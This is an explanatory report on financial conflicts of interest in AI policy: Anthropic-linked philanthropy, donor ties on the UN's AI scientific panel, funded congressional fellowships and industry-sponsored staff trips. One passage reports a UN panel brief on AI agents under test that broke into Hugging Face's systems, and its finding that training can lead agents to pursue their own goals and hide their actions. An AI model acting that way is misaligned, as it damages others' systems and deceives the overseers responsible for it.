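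What employees do after selling their shares would be more informative. Someone who has sold everything and left the company no longer gains much when Anthropic's value rises. If these former employees still avoid groups that want a pause, their choices probably reflect their beliefs more than their wealth. If they start funding such groups, the critics have a much better case. The comparison couldn't rule out that beliefs formed over years at the company had outlasted the shares.

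Even sincere donors could leave officials with a narrow range of advice. Coefficient acknowledged a similar problem in an October 2025 post, conceding that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urging other funders to correct its blind spots. But it also invites donors who can give more than $250,000 a year to join its own funds. New donors who follow its advice would add money but few new opinions. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services, but they add variety only to the extent that they disagree with Coefficient.

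### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the donors have different beliefs and different sources of wealth, so grouping them as "Anthropic money" hides a large difference in what each would lose if the company did badly. Moskovitz would be a billionaire even if Anthropic had never existed, which reduces the pressure on him, though not necessarily on the people who advise him. An Anthropic founder's wealth probably comes almost entirely from the company.

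Anthropic's employees don't always support the lightest regulation either. Transformer counted $401,250 in gifts from them to four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom effective altruists regard as champions of AI safety. The company gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. These gifts make it hard to argue that Anthropic's shareholders simply want as little regulation as possible. But they might prefer rules that Anthropic already follows and its competitors don't, so a gift to a pro-regulation candidate can also serve a commercial interest. The employees' total is also tiny compared with the founders' pledges.

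Groups funded by these donors also criticize Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023.

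The statement is good evidence against the claim that this money buys silence, but much weaker evidence against the selection argument, which is about who gets funded next. A group can criticise a company its donor favours and then have its next application refused. The Center's income over the next few years will therefore be better evidence than the statement, particularly if Coefficient and Anthropic employees give more to other groups over the same period. Even then, a funder might cut its support because it thought the statement was unfair or badly argued.

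The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also has a possible conflict of interest, because he has advised Elon Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic. He took a salary of one dollar and no shares, which removes most of the financial interest, though an adviser can feel loyal to a company without owning any of it. His role doesn't make the statement wrong or explain why more than a thousand other people signed it.

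### What recipients will accept

Recipients' policies cover gifts from employees much better than gifts from investors. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk management decisions, and that in practice it had generally been stricter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from frontier AI companies and any of their employees. Neither policy, as stated, covers someone who only owns shares. Tarbell's policy therefore rules out a $100 gift from an Anthropic engineer with $50,000 of the company's stock but allows a gift of millions from an outside investor with $500 million of it.

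Epoch AI accepts money from the AI companies themselves. When Transformer looked into the subject in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policies on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. The lack of a policy mattered more for FAR AI, which does technical research that the companies can use, than for MIRI, which wants AI development to stop and is therefore unlikely to attract many such gifts.

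Asking large donors what share of their wealth is in frontier AI companies would be more useful than banning gifts from all investors. Anyone with an ordinary pension fund probably owns a little of Alphabet, Google's parent, so a ban would exclude nearly every donor in a rich country. If Anthropic doubles in value, a donor with $50 million of a $10 billion fortune in the company becomes only 0.5% richer, while a donor whose whole fortune is in it becomes twice as rich. A nonprofit could refuse gifts from donors who have more than a certain share of their wealth in these companies, such as 10%, or accept the gifts and publish the figure.

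Anthropic has offered to match shares that its employees donate to charity, so the company funds part of any matched gift. A group that accepts employees' gifts but refuses company money would have to decide whether to accept the match. If it accepted the match but listed only the employee as the donor, readers of its donor list wouldn't learn that the company had contributed.

Anthropic's safety policy, announced in February 2026, recommends that leading developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky then noted in an online post that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do such reviews. A nonprofit that expects gifts of shares next year but owns none today could pass a narrow version of Anthropic's test, while a stricter version would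 also consider the donors' financial interests.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. But he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees spending their new wealth on improving their own industry, because they know more about it than about most other causes. An outright ban on such donations would lose that expertise, and some recipients would have trouble replacing the money.

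### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In September 2026, questions about donors to AI companies reached the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 members that February to review existing research for governments. The panel can't set rules, but the UN has described it as "the first global, fully independent scientific body" for assessing AI's effects. Governments that accept this description rely on its members to be impartial.

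The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflict of interest, and members to keep doing so throughout their terms. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text omits those three adjectives, so a member who regarded a donor's shares as only a perceived conflict might now leave them out in good faith.

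The resolution also calls for voluntary contributions to the panel to be public, but not members' declarations, so outsiders have no right to see those declarations.

The resolution also does not bar people who work for AI companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, and a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. He doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, even though governments broadly agreed during the negotiations that it should.

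The UN could have set up its panel differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended at most three experts with industry ties in each working group and a separate advisory council for companies. The European Union's (2025) rules for its own scientific panel on AI are stricter and call for experts who are "independent from any provider of AI systems". All four company employees whom Oweke counts would fail that test, and several of the UN panel's professors who have founded technology businesses might fail it too.

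Employment at a company is a much stronger tie than a grant from one of its shareholders, but it is easier to see. Anyone reading the panel's views on Google's models can look up which member works there, but would need to do more work to find out who funds a professor's nonprofit and what those donors own.

#### The co-chair's nonprofit

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and one of the panel's two chairs, has indirect ties of this kind through LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to try to develop a safer kind of AI. When LawZero began in 2025, its donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

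LawZero also has a grant of up to £697,756 from the British government's Alignment Project, which gets about a fifth of its money from OpenAI. If each backer's money were spread evenly over all the grants, about £145,000 of LawZero's grant would come from OpenAI. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that the money goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. Bengio also sits on the programme's advisory board. The British government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing individual grants, but didn't answer a question about which interests the board's members had declared.

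LawZero's funding doesn't give Bengio an obvious reason to be lenient with AI companies. He may have a stronger interest in criticising them, since LawZero's work becomes more valuable if the usual ways of training AI turn out to be unsafe. He has warned about AI risks for years and probably founded LawZero because of those concerns. Still, readers of the panel's reports would want to know about both LawZero's funding and his interest in its success.

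#### The July critique

The panel published its first, preliminary report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report named the panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. But the report didn't give amounts or conditions, separate money from in-kind support, or include declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is "not evidence of capture".

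They compare the panel with three other bodies:

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |

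Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to follow the first of these models. They also want a standing committee that can require members to step aside, and pooled funding that no single donor can link to a particular report. The committee would probably do more than the database, because it could keep a member with a conflict from drafting the chapter concerned, rather than only disclose the conflict in a published form.

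Tucker and colleagues are also troubled that the report gives prominence to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and much less space to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. These priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues object that the report never explains how the panel chose its topics, though they don't question those members' integrity. The report also relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, despite warning that developers often assess their own systems.

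This could be a selection effect, since safety donors have long supported scientists who study catastrophic risks. But the UN, not the donors, picked the panel's candidates from more than 2,600 applicants after a review by three UN bodies, as the Inquirer reported. The panel may also have ranked the risks correctly, but without a published method, outsiders can't tell whether the ranking reflects careful judgment or the participants' preferences.

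Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train the systems, which makes it harder to hold them accountable. That would suit AI companies, but the wording can be explained without donor influence. Salvaggio attributes it to an apparent attempt at neutrality and to earlier definitions from the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

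The critics disclose connections of their own. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both critiques, has received money from the Omidyar Network. If anything, the Omidyar money would have discouraged the criticism of the panel's funding.

#### The Byline Times report and the UN's position

On 21 September 2026, the panel released a brief about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that developers had neglected basic security. More seriously, it concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions.

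Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants" it has assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The UN requires members to declare conflicts, so it presumably expected some of them to have one, and acknowledging those conflicts is not an admission of bias. The important questions are how serious the conflicts were and what the UN did about them.

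The brief offers little evidence that these ties made the panel lenient. A panel that wanted to protect OpenAI's investors would be unlikely to use its first brief to describe a failure at OpenAI. An investor in Anthropic might enjoy seeing a competitor criticised, but the panel's concern about training methods extends to the whole industry. If anything influenced the brief, it was more likely the members' existing views about AI risk than their donors' shares. But one document can't settle the question, and nobody outside the panel knows what its members decided to leave out.

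The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel defends the panel's independence in general terms. Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. These protections mostly keep the UN itself from interfering and do little about influence from a member's own donors or employer. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. That is a real safeguard, but the public can't see which members had to recuse themselves or from what.

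The panel's leaders, including Bengio, also have unusual power over the rules on their own conflicts of interest. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides how to handle such conflicts. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they left its two chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write and administer the procedures.

Governments had already raised concerns about the panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, and that Britain called trust in the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy. The United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

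Publishing all 40 declarations would answer many of the factual questions, including whether any member listed a donor's shareholdings. The resolution does not mention donors' shareholdings, so a scientist whose nonprofit has money from an Anthropic investor could fill in the form carefully and still leave out that connection.

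## Fellowships that place AI advisers in Congress

Some AI advisers in Washington work inside the congressional offices that draft bills, while a nonprofit pays their salaries. The programmes that place them call them fellows, and two of these programmes have drawn most of the criticism. One is the Horizon Fellowship, which began with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In the other, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, placed a group of AI fellows in the Senate in 2023 with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

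### How a fellowship works

Horizon selects its fellows through written questions, interviews and a short paid work test. They then train part-time for about three months, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. After that they approach congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which decide whether to take them. Horizon pays them once they start, usually for a year, with a possible second term.

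Horizon fellows are well paid by government standards. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 class, lists a base salary of $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. A congressional office with a tight staff budget gets a full-time specialist at no cost. The host supervises and directs all of the fellow's work.

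### Which rules allow it

Press accounts usually name the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress. Two examples are Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The Act's text fits federal agencies much better than it fits Congress. It lets an agency borrow staff from universities and certain nonprofits for up to two years, and extend the loan by up to two more. Its definition of "Federal agency", in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, covers the executive branch, the courts and some of Congress's support bodies, such as the Library of Congress. It does not list members' offices or committees. The government's personnel office can add "similar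 agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with the Library of Congress.

Placements with members and committees therefore probably depend on each chamber's own rules. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) bars private supplements to members' office budgets but permits fellowships with conditions. The sponsor should be willing to put its sponsorship in writing, members may not raise money for a programme that supplies fellows to their own office, and members shouldn't give a fellow duties that bring any "direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization".

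That last condition mentions the sponsor but not the sponsor's donors. AAAS has little to gain from a law on chip exports, so on a literal reading a House fellow from AAAS could work on such a law even if Nvidia had helped pay for the fellowship. The manual also warns against giving "undue advantage to special interests", which arguably covers this case, but the member who wants the free help has to make that judgment. Fellows whom the House doesn't pay are not House employees, and the House Ethics Committee only recommends that offices hold them to House rules.

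The House manual doesn't apply to the Senate, where all six of the first AAAS fellows worked. The Senate is stricter than the House in that its Rule 41 requires an outsider who works full-time in an office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

In the executive branch, the organisation that pays an adviser's salary doesn't always bear the cost. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, stayed on Georgetown University's payroll, but the government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Horizon's fellows are more clearly privately funded, because Horizon funds their salaries itself.

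### Horizon and its donors

Open Philanthropy started the fellowship as its own project. It recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 class, and Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) notes that some of this went to the fellows' host organisations. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly worked for OpenAI as a contractor, ran the project and then turned it into an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

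In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's account of the report, the hosts included Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing scheme for AI. Critics feared that the network would focus Congress on long-term dangers rather than on rules that would restrict companies immediately.

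Horizon's funding has since become larger and harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles US tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million, or 47%, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both run donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts to charities. The tax filings name the organisation that runs the account, not the donor.

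Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. Like METR's policy, this doesn't exclude money from investors in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor, and outsiders can't tell whether any of the $14 million came from other investors.

Horizon's safeguard against donors' influence is its policy on which gifts to accept. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Horizon works independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who appears to want a specific policy outcome. He said its relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. Horizon takes no policy positions and says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology.

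This policy should stop a donor from buying support for a particular bill. It does less about a donor who wants Congress to pay more attention to advanced AI, who can get that just by funding more AI specialists. But the fellows don't all share Open Philanthropy's concerns. Some of Horizon's early fellows worked on auditing AI tools for fairness or on technology infrastructure in Africa, and the Washington Examiner found that some have published essays against heavy regulation and apocalyptic arguments about AI.

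### The AAAS cohort

AAAS has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, mostly with money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico article, traces its AI cohort to a dinner in July 2023, when Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out to the head of AAAS that the next class of fellows wouldn't start until September 2024. Mundie argued that Congress might have written its AI laws by then without specialist advice. By October 2023, AAAS had six AI fellows in Senate offices.

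At the time, Mundie was still advising Microsoft's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. He wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, to ask for money, and added a small amount of his own. He said he acted on his own initiative and hadn't discussed the idea with the companies he worked with. OpenAI confirmed that he hadn't acted on its behalf.

The five companies provided about 35% of the money, enough to pay for roughly two of the six fellows. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon. AAAS, Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or which office each fellow joined.

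| | Horizon | AAAS AI cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | More than a dozen in October 2023; over 100 current and former fellows by July 2026 | Six in the first cohort |
| Money | $30.1 million in recorded grants, 2022–2024 | About 35% from five AI companies; $150,000 from Horizon |
| Hosts | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | Five senators and the Senate Banking Committee |
| Who chose the fellows | Horizon, and then the host | AAAS |
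| Limits on donors | No gifts from donors who appear to seek specific policies | No company role in selection or placement |

Heinrich and Rounds each had fellows from both programmes, and some of the AAAS money came from Horizon, which Open Philanthropy had launched. According to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon has also given $240,000 to TechCongress, another fellowship programme, and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which has paid for technology staff in the executive branch. Each extra intermediary makes it harder for a congressional office to learn whose money pays its adviser.

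### Whether outside pay makes the advice worse

Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO told Bordelon that most people would object if big banks funded Banking Committee staff. He considers it a conflict of interest when fellows help produce legislation that benefits the companies paying them.

The comparison fits the AAAS cohort well, since the five companies sell the products that the Senate was thinking of regulating. It fits Horizon less well. Stretton later described Horizon's fellows as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress, but Horizon's largest known donor, Moskovitz, mainly wants to reduce the risks of AI. The interests behind the two programmes also conflict on some questions. For example, many effective altruists favour strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell them.

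The companies' money gives the AAAS fellows a conflict of interest, whose strength depends on what a fellow could gain or lose. Donors can't end an AAAS fellow's fixed term. A fellow who hopes to work for Google next year has a stronger reason to please Google, and two of the six fellows had already worked for big technology companies. But staff paid by Congress also leave for industry, so public salaries alone wouldn't remove that incentive.

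The best defence of these programmes is that the alternative, asking technology companies for advice, is often worse. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, once worked for a congressman who needed a position on a complicated cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer Moore's questions, so he asked a big technology company, and having to do so made him "deeply uncomfortable". An office with its own engineer can at least tell when a lobbyist is leaving something out. Moore argues that fellows' technical knowledge makes them a stronger check on special interests.

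That is a good argument for having fellows, but not for letting AI companies pay for them. TechCongress started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and later gave up corporate funding but kept placing fellows. It is also wary of applicants who want to work only on AI, whereas the AAAS cohort existed for that purpose.

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, objects instead that fellows typically leave within a year or two, so Congress must keep replacing expertise it never paid to develop. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who hosted one of the AAAS fellows, called fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting experts but said Wyden would rather have the money to hire them.

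### What the fellows can be shown to have changed

The reporting on the two programmes names offices, topics and donors, but it doesn't link any bill, clause or hearing to a fellow. The closest case is the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks introduced it in August 2025, after hosting a Horizon fellow. During the fellow's time there, Banks's office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final act.

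The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the legislation and got no reply. The timing suggests the fellow may have had some influence, but many Republican China hawks supported such measures without a fellow's help. Showing influence would require more specific evidence, such as a draft written by the fellow or a colleague's account of what the office had planned before the fellow arrived.

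According to Horizon's profiles of its fellows, one did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both then received offers to stay in government. So some fellows worked on policies that many effective altruists favour. It is unknown whether those policies would have been different without them, and an office that already favoured export controls might well have chosen a fellow who agreed.

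The most concrete achievement Zwetsloot cited in 2023 was that one fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, which had nothing to do with AI policy.

Fellows may have more influence after the fellowship ends. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. Horizon selects people who want such careers, so the figure doesn't show how many would have taken these jobs without the fellowship. Once the government hires a former fellow, the donors no longer pay the salary, but their money has influenced who was in a position to get the job. Staying in Congress is harder. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay, but just under a third could.

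AAAS has made its AI programme a regular part of its fellowships. It renamed the programme the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and invited applications for 2026–27 (Vanderbilt University, 2025). The 35% figure applies only to the first cohort, so it doesn't show whether the companies still contribute.

### Paying for the expertise publicly

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995 as part of a Republican push for smaller government. Committee heads requested the office's reports, about 750 in all, and a politically balanced board of legislators approved them. No company paid for the work, although this arrangement didn't remove politics from it.

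Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts the office's final budget at $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Although Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, the article favours public experts over the kind of fellowship Coefficient launched.

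On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican in the House introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The bill's lead sponsor, Mark Takano, wants "an office of independent experts" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The new office would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks, which would suit congressional staff drafting a bill better than a long report would.

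The bill doesn't say how much money the office would get. The most recent request was for $6 million, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). That is less than the roughly $10 million a year that donors gave Horizon between 2022 and 2024. A mid-level Horizon fellow costs about $150,000 a year with benefits, so $6 million would pay for 40 people at that rate, with nothing left for other expenses.

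Public funding wouldn't automatically make the office independent, either. According to Will, its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from industry for up to a year. An engineer on leave from OpenAI would have a job there to return to, and so would have a stronger tie to the company than a AAAS fellow whose salary comes partly from an OpenAI grant. The office could reduce the problem by keeping such people off work that affects their employer, but that might exclude an AI company's engineer from most of the questions Congress wants answered.

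Earlier bills to revive the office failed, and this one will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. Kosar thinks the obstacle is political, because voters tend to believe Congress already has too many staff.

Individual members of Congress can recruit AI advisers without a new agency. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has proposed making AI companies report dangerous incidents, is recruiting an AI specialist to his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January. In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, Irwin (2026) found no other House member who had recruited someone to work only on AI. The post is still a fellowship, but Moran is choosing the person himself, without a nonprofit deciding which candidates he meets.

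## Sponsored trips and courses for congressional staff

Few members of Congress have an AI specialist, so most aides who handle AI bills learn about the subject as they go, many of them on trips and courses that outside organisations pay for. The number of privately funded trips with AI as a stated purpose rose from 24 in 2022 to about 80 in 2023, and had reached 89 by the summer of 2024, according to LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024). LegiStorm, which compiles congressional records, probably counts each traveller as a trip, since 24 aides attended a single course at Stanford University in 2022. By the summer of 2024, sponsors had spent nearly $500,000 on AI travel that year, over $350,000 more than in all of 2023. The average cost per trip therefore rose from less than $1,900 to about $5,600.

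### What the travel rules allow

House rules let private sponsors, but not lobbyists, pay for travel connected with an aide's official duties. According to the sponsor's form in a filing for a February 2026 trip, published by the House Clerk (2026), a company or group that employs a federal lobbyist may pay only for attendance at a one-day event, and must give a reason if it offers a second night in a hotel. An organisation without a lobbyist may pay for a longer trip, as may any university, even one that employs lobbyists.

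The large AI companies all employ lobbyists. Sludge's *How Lobbyists Wine and Dine Members of Congress Despite Gift Ban* (2024) notes that some companies, including Microsoft, sponsor congressional travel directly. But because Google employs lobbyists, it couldn't pay to show aides around Texas for three days, while a nonprofit without lobbyists can, even if Google is one of its donors.

The nonprofit must declare any money or help it accepted to finance the trip, and whoever provided it must also file a form. These requirements don't cover general donations. Suppose a company gives a nonprofit $200,000 for its overall budget, with no trip in mind, and the nonprofit later spends $20,000 flying aides to that company's headquarters. The filing will list the company as a host but not as a funder.

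The House Ethics Committee must approve each trip in advance. Aides must apply at least 30 days before they leave, according to the House Clerk's *Traveler Form*, and the member they work for certifies that the trip serves their official duties and won't create the appearance of using public office for private gain. The sponsor supplies an hourly agenda, a list of invitees with reasons for inviting them, and its reasons for choosing the hotel. After the trip, the sponsor reports what it spent on each aide, and the aide has 15 days to file the papers. Wilful false statements can lead to prosecution. The Senate has its own version of these forms. CES's *Private Sponsor Travel Certification Form*, for a technology trade show, includes a similar question about a second night.

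These checks make it hard to pass off a holiday as work. But sponsors don't have to name their regular donors or invite anyone who disagrees with the hosts. Sludge (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, Center Forward, a 501(c)(4) that doesn't disclose its donors, took House aides to Seattle for a trip largely about AI and its energy supply.

### The Innovative Future Collective

The Innovative Future Collective (IFC) is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit that takes congressional aides to AI companies in cities including San Francisco, New York and London. Two fundraisers for Democratic Senate campaigns, Ashley Kennedy and Tonya Fulkerson, founded it. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) found that 12 of IFC's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six of them lobbied for AI companies or investors, such as OpenAI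 and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

IFC doesn't name its donors, but *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation* (Shaw, 2026) found that Google and Amazon both list it among the organisations they fund. IFC's founders, Kennedy and Fulkerson, also work as campaign fundraisers. An aide whose senator depends on them to raise money may find it awkward to turn down their invitation or to criticise the companies they introduce. There is no evidence that anyone has exchanged a donation for a place on a trip.

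IFC calls its trips educational and told Sludge, the news site that employs Moore and Shaw, that it "does not engage in advocacy". That may be true of its own staff, but the companies' policy executives give many of the briefings, and advocacy is part of their job. IFC has lobbyists as advisers but doesn't employ any, so it can still offer trips of several days.

The planned agenda for a San Francisco trip in June 2025, attached to the House Clerk's *House Invitee List*, was more varied than one would expect from the list of advisers. Aides were to hear OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a conference, see a demonstration at Anthropic, and visit Stanford's AI laboratory and a public hospital. The guest at the first dinner, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which has warned that AI could cause human extinction, was to speak for 15 minutes and take questions for 30.

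Every listed speaker on the February 2026 trip to Los Angeles worked for a company or for IFC. In one day, aides met with the drone maker AeroVironment, Disney, Universal, the data company Snowflake and a virtual reality start-up. One of the aides was a committee counsel who works on AI regulation. The hosts don't all want the same laws, though. Disney's session covered protecting creators' rights, an issue on which film studios and AI developers often disagree.

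The term "luxury" fits some parts of these trips better than others. IFC planned to put the San Francisco group in the Ritz-Carlton at $389 a night, although its price comparison included a Courtyard hotel at $288. It said cheaper hotels were in unsafe areas, were too small or lacked space for breakfast meetings. The flights were in economy class.

### The ITI Institute's trip to Austin

The ITI Institute is a 501(c)(3) whose parent, the Information Technology Industry Council, is a trade association for technology companies. It invited more than 70 House aides to Austin, Texas, for a tour from 26 to 28 May 2026. Twelve confirmed and ten went, one of whom missed the main day of visits, according to the House Clerk's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026). *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen went. The ten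 who went included three counsels from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees AI, and an adviser to the majority whip. The legislative director for Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI task force, went to both Austin and Los Angeles.

The final agenda lists 34 speakers. Twenty-six worked for ten technology and industrial companies, including Google, Nvidia, Dell, Amazon and Samsung. Four came from the University of Texas, two from baseball clubs that use AI, and two from the institute and its parent. About a third worked in policy, public affairs or government relations. No speaker represented consumers, workers, AI safety groups or the states whose AI laws several of the companies want Congress to override.

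The agenda looks more like an industry tour than a lobbying campaign. Most sessions were about chips, data centres and robots, and no session description mentions a bill or state AI laws, though either could easily have come up over dinner.

The House filings give the cost of each trip for one aide:

| | Los Angeles (IFC) | Austin (ITI Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | $856 | $1,121.95 |
| Lodging | $598 | $422.90 |
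| Meals | $147 | $229.46 |
| Other | $85 | None |
| Total | $1,686 | $1,774.31 |

At that price, ten aides would have cost the institute less than $18,000. The time that senior staff at the host companies contributed was probably worth more, but the sponsor doesn't have to put a dollar value on it.

The institute told the Ethics Committee that it alone planned, organised and paid for the trip, and that nobody else had given money or help to finance it. Both statements can be accurate even if technology companies fund the institute's general budget. The filing doesn't list the institute's donors.

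### Whether the Austin trip affected the AI bill

On 4 June, a week after the aides flew home, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Shaw put the gap at four days, which is correct only if you exclude weekends and the day of release. The draft includes preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. The trade association behind the trip praised the draft, and its chief executive looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation".

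The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This is narrower than Shaw's description of the draft as barring states from enacting new AI regulations for three years. The draft would also displace some existing laws, such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Bullock explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft's reach is uncertain because no earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

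The aides had four full working days between their return and the release. Writing the draft in that time would have meant producing 67 pages of legislation a day, and members of both parties would also have had to agree on the text. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) names four other members who supported the release.

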